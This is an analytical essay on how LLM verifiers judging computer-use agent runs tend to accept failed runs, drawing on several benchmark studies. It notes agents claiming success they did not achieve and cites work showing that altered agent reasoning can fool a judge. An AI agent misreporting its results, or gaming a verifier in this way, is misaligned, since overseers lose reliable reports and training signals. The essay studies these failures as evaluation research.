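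Some of the repairs can't have contributed to this improvement, because adding a sentence to an instruction doesn't change how a script scores a run that an agent has already finished. The rise in TPR probably came mostly from other repairs, such as correcting wrong reference answers and fixing how the scripts compared punctuation and number formats.

The comparison may also make the repaired scripts look more accurate than they are. The AgentRewardBench runs came from weaker agents than the one in the main VisualWebArena experiment, and some runs failed in obvious ways, such as looping or reaching a "page not found" error. Scripts and people should agree more often on runs like these than on near misses by a stronger agent. Andrade and colleagues report repairs only for VisualWebArena, not for OSWorld.

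They cite the wrong paper for the human labels, crediting the dataset to Men and colleagues, who published a different benchmark with almost the same name, Agent-RewardBench. The dataset they describe has human labels for VisualWebArena runs and ranks verifiers by precision, which matches AgentRewardBench by Lù and colleagues. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dataset and credits it to Lù and colleagues.

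### A correct answer without evidence

In some runs, a careful reader disagrees with the script's result even though the script has no bug. One example is the classified-ads run in which the verifier's feedback began "Great job!" The user wanted the most specific location given for the item with a Black Friday logo in its picture. The agent's only action was to stop with the answer "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)". This matched the benchmark's answer, so the script passed the run.

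The verifier accepted it too. It noted that two ads showed the logo and that clicking either would lead to a page with the location. It then stated that the agent had given the location from that page, which the agent had never visited. The agent may have had some basis for its answer, because its prompt included a text version of the page it was on. The verifier did not receive that text and had no evidence that the answer was right.

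Because the script passed the run, the verifier's verdict counts as correct and raises its true positive rate. Under OSReward's rules, an answer that the agent did not verify fails even if it is correct, so the same verdict would be a false positive. The same verifier can therefore look more lenient on OSReward than on VisualWebArena.

The same problem arises in the example of the canvas print with grapes. A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) falls if it rejects the run because the agent never compared prices, since the benchmark counts that run as a success. Andrade and colleagues cite such disagreements as one reason a stricter verifier can appear to get worse at recognising successes.

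The better rule depends on what the verdict is for. Someone who asks for a location and gets the right one has what they wanted, so the script's rule is reasonable for scoring the outcome. It is a poor rule for training, because rewarding the Black Friday run would teach the agent to answer without looking, and most such answers would be wrong. OSReward's rule is also the fairer test of a verifier, because a verifier has no answer key and can accept an unsupported answer only by assuming it is true.

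### Runs that scripts wrongly failed

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Zihan Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that scripts had failed, 57 from OSWorld and 93 from AgentRewardBench. The scripts were wrong in 15.3% of the runs, but only some of these errors would make a verifier look too lenient. Those were the 16 runs (10.7%) in which the agent had done the task. In one of these, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the script failed it.

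The other 7 wrong verdicts (4.7%) were on broken tasks. One OSWorld task involved the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information. Counting this as a failure is unfair to the agent, but a verifier that accepts the run is still wrong, because the agent didn't do what the user asked.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Successes that the script failed | Broken tasks |
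|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14%) | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (22%) | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13%) | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Each benchmark's sample is small, but the VisualWebArena figure is close to the 15% implied by the comparison with human labels above. The overall figure of 10.7% has a 95% interval from 6.7% to 16.6%. Because Zihan Dong and colleagues sampled only failed runs, the audit can't show how often scripts pass runs they should fail.

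The method could be circular, because two language models reviewed all 150 runs, and models with agreement bias would tend to accept the runs and blame the scripts. People checked 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed, and the results don't suggest that this happened. On those 104 runs, the two models called 13.5% and 7.7% of the scripts' verdicts wrong, while the two groups of people called 20.2% and 13.5% wrong. These differences show that reviewers often disagree about what counts as success.

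*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked a larger set of OSWorld runs while testing VAGEN, a verifier that can inspect the computer after the agent has stopped. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, and the scripts passed 55.9% of its runs. The researchers reviewed every passing run and found none that should have failed. Two annotators then reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. One judged 37 of them successful and the other 35, and the researchers relabeled as successes only the 34 that both had accepted. Those 34 were about 21% of the agent's recorded failures, even though XLANG Lab had already repaired the benchmark.

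The scripts had rejected these runs for various reasons:

- The task was to switch Chrome to Korean. The agent did so with shell commands instead of the browser's settings menu, and the script did not recognise this route.
- The agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua and name the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script's list had only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
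- The agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only at column C.

The file name is clearly acceptable. The column is more debatable, because a user might not want an empty column in the middle of the table.

These corrections made one verifier look much less lenient. Cui and colleagues ran ZeroGUI, which judges a run from its screenshots alone, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judging model. Their published rates imply that it accepted about 60 of 159 failures (38%) when measured against the scripts, but about 31 of 125 (25%) when measured against the human labels. Its bias score fell from about +11 points to +1, partly because the corrected labels contain more successes and fewer failures. The verifier was still somewhat lenient, since it accepted a quarter of failed runs but rejected only 12% of successful ones.

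The share of recorded failures that are really successes also depends on the agent. Cui and colleagues repeated the check with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. Their figures imply that people overturned roughly 25 of its 280 recorded failures, or 9%, compared with 21% for the Claude agent. A stronger agent has fewer real failures, so the successes a script misses make up more of the recorded failures. Suppose a script misses 10% of successes. If an agent really succeeds on 25 of 100 tasks, about 3% of its recorded failures are successes. If it succeeds on 90, the script records 19 failures, and 9 of them are successes. For agents that now score above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, even a modest rate of script errors could badly distort a verifier's measured TNR.

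### Errors in human labels

People make labelling errors too, and the evidence suggests that they more often accept bad runs than reject good ones. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled successful. The expert judged 8 (27%) to be failures. In one of those 8, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a mattress advert whose picture was a phone screenshot.

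Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the labelled successes, not of the failed runs. The estimate is also rough, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 44% from 30 runs. A single expert applied guidelines that the original annotators did not have, so some of the 8 may reflect a stricter definition of success rather than a mistake.

If the finding holds more widely, it weakens the evidence for the repaired VisualWebArena scripts. Their precision of 100% means that they accepted only runs that human annotators had labelled as successes. If some of those labels were wrong, the scripts were wrong to accept the same runs.

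A second experiment by Rosset and colleagues shows that people can miss failures. At least two annotators judged each of 106 web runs, then saw the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, a system that checks each run against a rubric. They changed 34 of their verdicts (about 17%), 31 of them from success to failure.

One annotator described a mistake similar to agreement bias in a model. The task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the result because the agent had applied the right filters and sorted by price, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered list. The annotator said such cases had made them more careful about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

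Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, since 33 of the 34 changes were towards its verdict. Deference alone doesn't explain the Porsche case, because anyone can check the cheaper listing in the screenshot. To separate deference from genuine correction, a researcher could show annotators false criticisms of successful runs and count how many verdicts they change.

OSReward collects three independent labels for each run and sends disagreements to a meta-review, which should catch many individual mistakes. This is less effective against leniency that the annotators share. If all three overlook the cheaper Porsche, their labels agree and there is no meta-review. The rule against unverified answers may help here, because it requires annotators to look for evidence in the run instead of asking only whether the answer seems right.

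### How much of the measured bias could be label error?

These audits make it possible to estimate a correction. Let e be the share of a script's recorded failures that were really successes, F the verifier's true false positive rate, and T the share of those hidden successes that it accepts. The measured rate is then a weighted average,

measured rate = (1 − e)·F + e·T

and solving for F gives

F = (measured rate − e·T) / (1 − e)

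The table applies this to Gemini 2.5 Flash, assuming that the verifier accepts hidden successes as often as other successes, which is 90% of the time on VisualWebArena and 97% on OSWorld. The 8% in the first row follows from the repaired scripts' TPR of 92%. If the scripts missed 8% of successes when they scored the agent at 47%, the agent actually succeeded on about 51% of tasks. Out of every 100 tasks, 53 were therefore recorded as failures, and about 4 of those 53, or 8%, were successes.

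| Benchmark | Measured false positive rate | Assumed e | Basis for e | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 53% | 8% | Repaired scripts against human labels | 50% |
| VisualWebArena | 53% | 13% | Zihan Dong and colleagues, unrepaired scripts | 47% |
| OSWorld | 37% | 9% | Cui and colleagues, UI-TARS runs | 31% |
| OSWorld | 37% | 14% | Zihan Dong and colleagues | 27% |
| OSWorld | 37% | 21% | Cui and colleagues, Claude runs | 21% |

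On VisualWebArena, this kind of label error probably accounts for about 3 of the 53 points, and by these estimates at most 6. On OSWorld it could account for 6 to 10. The last row is less relevant because the OSWorld runs in the 2025 experiments came from UI-TARS-1.5, a weaker agent than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Label errors could explain the whole bias only if they were far more common than any audit has found for agents of this strength. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects 10% of successes. For it to accept only 10% of actual failures, about 54% of the recorded failures would have to be mislabeled successes. On OSWorld, the figure would be about 36%.

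Failures that the benchmark records as successes would make the true bias larger. If 27% of VisualWebArena's recorded successes were really failures, as in the expert's AgentRewardBench sample, and the verifier accepted 90% of them, its false positive rate would be about 60% instead of 53%. The 27% figure is a pessimistic assumption and rests on 8 runs from a mix of benchmarks.

Label errors matter more for the best verifiers because they could account for a larger share of those verifiers' smaller measured bias. On the same OSWorld runs, Andrade and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted 14% of failures and rejected 10% of successes. If 9% of the recorded failures were really successes, GPT-5 would have accepted about 6% of the real failures, and if 14% were, about 2%. In either case, GPT-5 would be slightly too strict on OSWorld rather than too lenient.

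## How large is the bias, and where does it appear?

Two large studies have measured agreement bias. Andrade and colleagues tested 14 verifiers in 2025, and Sun and colleagues tested 27 in 2026. Outside a subset of deliberately hard cases, the verifiers accepted 8% to 74% of failed runs, depending on the model, the agent and the benchmark.

### Fourteen verifiers on two benchmarks

Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs, roughly one for each task in VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The VisualWebArena agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the OSWorld agent was UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained specially to operate graphical interfaces. The verifiers used models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, and a model with extended reasoning switched on counted as a separate verifier. Each verifier saw the whole run. The table gives the results for eight of these verifiers without self-grounded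 verification.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | TNR on VisualWebArena | TNR on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96% | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 31% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 42% | 28% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 52% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 71% | 59% | 83% |
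| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 71% | 86% |

All 14 verifiers were better at accepting successes than at rejecting failures. The stronger models were much better at rejecting failures but slightly worse at accepting successes, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 62 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 8 for GPT-5.

The study's text understates the worst cases. It describes failure detection "as low as 50%", but four of the verifiers in the table have an overall TNR below 50%, and two fall below 30% on VisualWebArena, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted nearly three quarters of the failed runs. The 50% figure roughly fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in most of the detailed tests. The overall rates also understate the problem somewhat, because they give the two benchmarks equal weight. OSWorld, where the verifiers did better, has fewer than half as many tasks as VisualWebArena.

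The leniency is unlikely to be the result of an unusually poor prompt or set-up, because verifiers with the same design were about as precise as the best earlier one. On the VisualWebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, the design had a precision of 80% with o4-mini, compared with 75% for WebJudge, the best verifier previously listed there, using the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the design reached 73%.

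### Stronger agents and longer runs

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted fewer failed runs from the two weaker agents than from its own (37% against 53%), but it also accepted fewer of their successful runs (84% for the Gemini 2.0 agent and 80% for the GPT-4o agent, against 90% for its own). Its balanced accuracy was only 3 to 5 points higher on the weaker agents, so it was mostly accepting fewer of their runs, whether they succeeded or failed, and was not much better at telling the two apart.

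Andrade and colleagues conclude that agreement bias gets worse as the agent becomes more capable than the verifier. The results fit this conclusion: Gemini 2.0 rejected only 28% of the failures of the stronger Gemini 2.5 agent. However, the comparison covers five pairings on one benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 was the strong agent in every case, so the agent's own ability might explain the pattern, rather than the gap between agent and verifier. GPT-5, which is more capable than the Gemini 2.5 agent, still accepted 29% of that agent's failures.

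Run length had a more surprising effect. The next table averages results from three verifiers, built on GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5, in a test where the VisualWebArena agent could take up to 60 steps.

| Benchmark | Steps in run | Agent's success rate | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 1–5 | 57% | 91% | 40% |
| VisualWebArena | 6–19 | 36% | 88% | 46% |
| VisualWebArena | Over 20 | 17% | 64% | 65% |
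| OSWorld | 1–10 | 54% | 97% | 41% |
| OSWorld | 11–20 | 20% | 97% | 49% |
| OSWorld | 21–30 | 16% | 89% | 63% |
| OSWorld | Over 30 | 2% | 67% | 89% |

The verifiers caught more failures in long runs than in short ones, even though a long run gives them more to read and more places to miss a mistake. This is probably because these agents mostly produced long runs when they were lost. UI-TARS, for example, repeatedly opened irrelevant applications or deleted files. Such failures are easy to see, whereas an agent that puts the wrong deodorant in the cart after two actions leaves little sign of the mistake.

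On VisualWebArena, balanced accuracy stayed at about 65% to 67% for all three lengths, because the verifiers rejected more of the successes in longer runs as well as more of the failures. On OSWorld it rose from 69% to 78%, but the figure for the longest runs is unreliable. Only around three of the roughly 145 runs that went past 30 steps succeeded, so the TPR of 67% is based on very few cases. The VisualWebArena figures are also inconsistent, since the published group sizes add up to 3,003 verdicts but there were only 2,730.

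Sun and colleagues found the opposite when they compared eight verifiers with OSWorld's scripts. In runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to giving the verifiers only the last five screenshots, which may not show whether a long task is complete. In a separate test on OSReward, giving verifiers up to 16 screenshots made no consistent difference, but that test averaged over runs of all lengths, so it does not rule out their explanation.

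I think a difference between the agents is the more likely reason.

Most of the OSWorld runs that Sun and colleagues used succeeded, whereas UI-TARS failed 78% of its tasks. A capable agent often takes many steps because the task needs them, so its long failed runs can look like competent work that is missing one part.

Differences between the agents could also explain why two studies disagree about platforms. In the 2025 study, every verifier tested on both benchmarks caught more failures on the desktop than on the web. But Sun and colleagues found that verifiers matched the benchmarks' scripts most often on mobile, less often on the web and least often on the desktop, where even the best verifiers disagreed with the scripts on about a quarter of runs. On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the verifier accepted and the script marked as failures, though some of those will be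 script errors.

### Twenty-seven verifiers on human-labelled runs

Sun and colleagues wrote new tasks for OSReward instead of reusing an existing benchmark, so that faulty scripts and old runs would not distort the results. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, in runs of up to 100 steps. Of the 1,019 runs, 440 succeeded and 579 failed. Each verifier received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning, whereas verifiers in the 2025 study were not given the reasoning.

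The table shows eight of the 27 verifiers. The last two columns cover the hard subset of 284 runs.

| Verifier | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | TPR, hard subset | TNR, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
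| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 95.5% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

On average, the 27 verifiers accepted 23% of failed runs and rejected 7% of successful ones. Sun and colleagues report three accepted failures for every rejected success, and about two for the strongest verifiers. The published rates for all 27 imply a ratio of about 4.5 to one, so the three-to-one figure may come from a smaller group. The ratio for the strongest verifiers is partly due to there being more failed runs than successful ones. The top three accepted about 12% of failures and rejected about 8% of successes, so their ratio would be 1.5 to one if failures and successes were equally common.

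An accuracy of 90% may be close to what one careful person achieves. All three annotators gave the same label to 75% of the runs, so pairs of them agreed on about 83% on average. If they all erred equally often and independently, each was right about 91% of the time. That estimate is too high if annotators often make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports higher pairwise agreement, 88.4% on 931 phone runs, which fits the finding that mobile runs are the easiest to judge.

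At least three models appear in both studies, and all three accepted a smaller share of failed runs on OSReward than in the 2025 study. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26% instead of 45%, GPT-5 nano 29% instead of 35%, and GPT-5 12% instead of 22%. The studies used different runs, labels and inputs, and it is unclear which of these caused the difference. A model's false positive rate on one benchmark does not reliably predict its rate on another.

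Price matters too, because training needs many verdicts. Judging all 1,019 runs cost about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash. Their accuracy differed by less than 3 points, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted 20% of failures, compared with 11% for Opus. A modest reinforcement-learning experiment with 51,200 verdicts would cost around $4,000 with Opus, so developers have a strong incentive to use a cheaper verifier, even if it is more lenient.

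### Runs that look finished

The hard subset consists mostly of runs that the annotators had disagreed about. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, kept 284 and corrected 18 wrong labels. Many of the failures look like successes. In one run, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the result was zero even though the source data visibly wasn't. In another, the agent never ran "git status", which the task required.

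Every verifier's accuracy fell by at least 20 points on this subset, to an average of 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 69.7%. A verifier that always answered "fail" would get the same score, but it would miss every success, while Opus 4.8 identified 70% of them. Qwen3-VL-30B identified only 3 of the 198 failures.

The researchers chose difficult runs and deliberately included more failures, so these figures don't estimate how often verifiers err in ordinary use. They are more useful for showing which failures verifiers miss. Verifiers had the most trouble when the agent had misread the screen, and the next most when it had clicked or typed the wrong thing. Planning mistakes were easier to catch, probably because they show up in the agent's written reasoning. Windows runs were the hardest to judge.

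### Verifiers that err towards strictness

Four of the 27 verifiers rejected successes at a higher rate than they accepted failures: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5. For GPT-5, the difference was about one point. Strictness does not seem to be specific to one company or model size. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly lenient, and GPT-5.5 was slightly lenient.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2 mostly erred by rejecting successful runs and Gemini by accepting failed ones. If a developer used each to select training data from OSReward, GPT-5.2 would keep about 366 runs, of which 12% were failures, and discard 119 of the 440 successes. Gemini would keep about 571 runs, of which 26% were failures.

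By its published rates, GPT-5.2, a strict verifier, made about 164 mistakes, and only about 45 of them were accepted failures of any kind. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that accepting an incomplete task was the most common error of every verifier and made up at least 48% of its mistakes.

A strict verifier can still be poor at telling successes from failures. On the hard subset, GPT-5.2 caught more failures than any other verifier, but it also rejected 70% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy was 54%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

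*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a more impressive exception. Its verifier scores each run and accepts those scoring at least 0.75. Three annotators who did not know the scores checked 480 accepted and 480 rejected runs from 16 applications. None of the accepted runs was an outright failure, and only five were partial successes. Among the rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) had fully succeeded. The high threshold may partly explain these results, since it turns doubtful cases into rejections. Because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs, the results show how reliable each verdict is, not the verifier's TPR and TNR.

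The prompt can also reverse the direction of the errors. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team, includes 272 human-labelled OSWorld runs. With the prompt from ZeroGUI, models judge only whether the run succeeded, and all six models tested were lenient. With the prompt from a verifier called SE-WSM, models must also identify redundant steps, the first mistake and a better action, and six of seven were strict.

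For GLM-4.5V, the best of these models, changing the prompt lowered the TPR from 93% to 77% and raised the TNR from 71% to 84%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, so the model had become stricter but no more accurate. In one run, it recognised that the agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma, but then reasoned its way to rejecting the run. Andrade and colleagues had found leniency across 28 scoring templates, but those mostly varied how the model expressed its verdict. Asking the model to look for specific faults seems to have a larger effect.

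### Verdicts on single steps

Most evidence on agreement bias concerns verdicts on whole runs. Much less is known about verdicts on single steps, which developers need in order to correct an agent while it works.

*CUARewardBench* has labels for 346 steps, 182 good and 164 bad. A step is good if it makes success more likely and bad if it makes it less likely. The annotators left out most steps that were merely redundant. They chose good steps that were not obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable. They also included some bad steps from successful runs and some good steps from failed ones.

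The table shows the share of good steps that four models accepted and the share of bad steps they rejected. The prompt adapted from OpenCUA, an open-source agent project, gives the model the run only up to the step being judged, while the SE-WSM prompt gives it the whole run.

| Model | Good steps accepted, OpenCUA prompt | Bad steps rejected, OpenCUA prompt | Good steps accepted, SE-WSM prompt | Bad steps rejected, SE-WSM prompt |
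|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80% | 42% | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83% | 35% | 85% | 34% |
| GLM-4.5V | 89% | 45% | 66% | 68% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71% | 51% | 89% | 27% |

Of the 13 combinations of model and prompt in the full results, 11 were lenient. GLM-4.5V accepted more than half of the bad steps with the OpenCUA prompt, although it accepted only 29% of failed runs with the ZeroGUI prompt. The difference probably exaggerates how much harder single steps are to judge, because the annotators picked bad steps that looked reasonable. The SE-WSM prompt, which shows how the run continued, made GLM-4.5V stricter here too, but it made GUI-Owl-32B much more lenient.

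*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports much better results on ordinary steps. It compared two step-level verifiers with expert labels on 200 steps drawn at random from synthesised runs. The verifier that judged whether an action had been carried out correctly agreed with the experts on 90.6% of steps, and the one that judged whether a planned action was feasible and likely to help agreed on 88.7%. These figures do not show whether the errors came mostly from wrongly accepting steps or wrongly rejecting them.

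*OS-Oracle* (2025) tested 13 models on 738 single actions from phones, websites and desktops, with experts deciding whether each action advanced the task. GPT-5 was right about 68% of them and GPT-4o about 62%. The published results give only accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and TPR, but together these put limits on the error rates. If A is a model's accuracy and F its F1 score, the share of all actions that it correctly accepts is

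F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

Subtracting the share of actions that a model correctly accepts from its accuracy, A, gives the share that it correctly rejects. No model can correctly accept more actions than were good, or correctly reject more than were bad. Across all 13 models, these limits imply that between 46% and 56% of the actions were good. GPT-4o must then have accepted 69% to 84% of the good actions and rejected only 43% to 53% of the bad ones, so it was lenient. GPT-5 could have been either lenient or strict.

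A further weakness of tests with one labelled action per screen, according to *Beyond Binary* (2026), is that a verifier can get the label right without understanding what the other possible actions would do. That paper's benchmark, BBBench, covers many actions on each screen and sorts them into four levels of quality, to check whether a verifier's scores rise with the level. In *OSWorld-Pro*, model judges have to identify which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it. Because both tests require more than a yes or no, a verifier could correctly recognise that a step helped but still overrate how much it achieved.

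## Why do verifiers accept failed runs?

There are five main explanations for why a verifier accepts a failed run. It may not apply its knowledge of the task, its training may have rewarded agreeable answers, it may give more weight to the agent's account than to the screen, it may misread small visual details, or the record may leave out the evidence needed to detect the failure. The last two explain why a verifier makes mistakes, but not why it mostly errs by accepting failed runs.

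### Knowledge that goes unused

Andrade and colleagues argue that the model often has the knowledge to do the task but doesn't use it when it evaluates a run. For example, before seeing the deodorant run, the model was asked how people normally do such a task. It listed opening the category, sorting by price, looking for "killer" on the packaging and going through the checkout. The agent did none of these things, but the ordinary verifier still accepted the run.

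If this explanation is right, having the model describe the normal procedure should help, provided that the run doesn't distort the description. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on VisualWebArena fit this prediction. When the model wrote the description and the verdict in one response, with the run already in view, its TNR rose only from 47% to 49%. When it wrote the description in a separate step, before seeing the run, its TNR reached 67% to 71%, depending on the prompt. With the better prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 68.5% to 77.5%, so the verifier got better at telling successes from failures and wasn't just rejecting more runs.

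Andrade and colleagues suggest that a description written with the run in view drifts towards what the agent did. They call this drift a form of agreement bias, which makes the explanation nearly circular. They also don't report how often these descriptions left out a step that the agent had skipped. Pasting the descriptions into a fresh request for a verdict would help locate the cause. If the TNR stayed near 49%, the descriptions were the problem, but if it rose to about 70%, the problem was writing them together with the verdict.

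Text-only judges showed a similar pattern earlier. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 graded answers to maths problems and failed in 14 of 20 trials with an ordinary prompt. Asking it to solve the problem first, in the same response, cut the failures to 6, and giving it a solution it had worked out separately cut them to 3. Solving the problem in the same response helped far more than describing how to do the task in the same response did in computer use, possibly because a maths solution ends in an answer the judge can compare directly, whereas a judge with a description of how to shop must still check every step.

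Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be why the verifier accepts failed runs. With a web-search tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash's true negative rate (TNR) was 44%, slightly lower than without it. But task descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which by itself accepted 74% of failed VisualWebArena runs, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's TNR to 69%. So a model can describe a task well enough to help another verifier and still be a poor verifier itself.

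The reason verifiers don't use this knowledge is less clear. Andrade and colleagues cite research by Allen-Zhu and Li on how the presentation of information can keep a model from retrieving what it has learned, but they did not test whether this happens when a verifier reads a run.

### Training on human approval

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a correct one. Andrade and colleagues cite research on sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues and suggest that models learn to confuse what is true with what satisfies a rater. They are reasoning by analogy, since none of their experiments varies how a model was trained. A direct test would compare a model's verdicts before and after training on human ratings. If the explanation is right, the model should be clearly more lenient after that training.

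The closest evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about images. *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of the open models LLaVA and Qwen-VL trained on example answers tended to say "yes" even when the correct answer was "no". Further training on pairs of better and worse answers made them lean towards "no" instead. Training on preferences can therefore reduce yes-saying, but its effect presumably depends on which answers are labelled as better. Human raters may well prefer different answers from those labelled as better in *VaPR*'s data, so this result doesn't rule out the approval explanation.

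The strict verifiers also don't fit a simple version of this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models on human feedback, yet GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 erred towards strictness on OSReward. If training on approval pushes models towards leniency, other parts of their training can evidently outweigh it.

### Do models simply tend to say yes?

Some smaller vision-language models answer "yes" too often. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model, on pairs of nearly identical questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other "no". On three of six benchmarks, the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although only about half of the correct answers were "yes".

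Chan and colleagues traced part of this tendency to attention, the set of weights that controls how much each part of the input influences the model's output. Models of this kind often give most of their attention to the system text at the start of the input, which has little to do with the question. The researchers set the weights on this text to zero in the last 8 of the model's 32 layers and divided the freed attention between the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had. For example, if the system text had 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would then have 67% and the question 33%.

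The model then answered "yes" much less often. On Winoground, which tests whether a model takes account of a caption's word order, the share of pairs with both answers correct more than doubled. Removing the attention without redistributing it had little effect. On MME, which has many questions about famous artworks and landmarks, redistribution reduced the number of "yes" answers but didn't improve accuracy. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies by default on a coarse impression of its input, which is often sufficient to recognise a landmark but not to detect a change in word order.

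A coarse impression could also explain the deodorant verdict, because a search for deodorant followed by deodorant in the cart roughly matches the task. But this is speculation until someone tries the intervention on a computer-use verifier. LLaVA-1.5 7B is also far weaker than the models developers now use as verifiers.

Language models can also be biased toward answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, rephrased two-option questions about legal texts as yes-or-no questions about the first option. In English, all five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option for 2,129 of 3,394 questions but said "yes" to it only 1,249 times. When the question became "Do you disagree...?", so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second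 option. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Text-only models are also lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well they judged model-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The task involved no screenshots or GUI agent, so this kind of leniency doesn't depend on misreading a screenshot or believing an agent.

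Together with Braun's results, this suggests that the models lean towards approving work rather than towards the word "yes". The verifier's leniency on numerical scales, which involve no "yes", also supports this interpretation.

Some of the bias behaves like a lenient threshold, but the verifier also has trouble telling successful runs from failed ones. If the threshold were the only problem, requiring more confidence before accepting a run should largely solve it. Andrade and colleagues tried this by sampling eight verdicts per run and using 605 labelled runs to choose a better cut-off. The share of failed runs the verifier rejected (TNR) rose from 41% to 68%, but the share of successful runs it accepted (TPR) fell from 92% to 77%.

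### The agent's account and the screen

Sun and colleagues reran twelve of their OSReward judges with parts of the input removed or changed. The table compares the average effects with those of rerunning the judges on unchanged input with random sampling.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only its thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
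| Show a different selection of screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Rerun the same input with random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that verdicts depend more on the agent's own narrative than on the screenshots, so a confident claim of success can lead a judge to accept a failed run. They call this the mechanism behind the leniency bias.

Verifiers can accept a failed run because they believe the agent's own account of it. In a run described by Lù and colleagues, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It mistook an energy drink for that item and opened the wrong product, but the judge said it had reached the correct page. In another run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a filter and then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides causal evidence by changing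 only the agent's written reasoning while keeping the screenshots and actions the same. This produced many false positives.

However, the OSReward test doesn't show that the narrative causes most of the leniency, because the comparison is uneven. The text covers the whole run, while the judges normally see only the last five screenshots, so removing the text also removes most of the information about earlier steps. The screenshot tests always left some screenshots in place. A fairer comparison would give one group of judges all the screenshots and no text, and another all the text and no screenshots.

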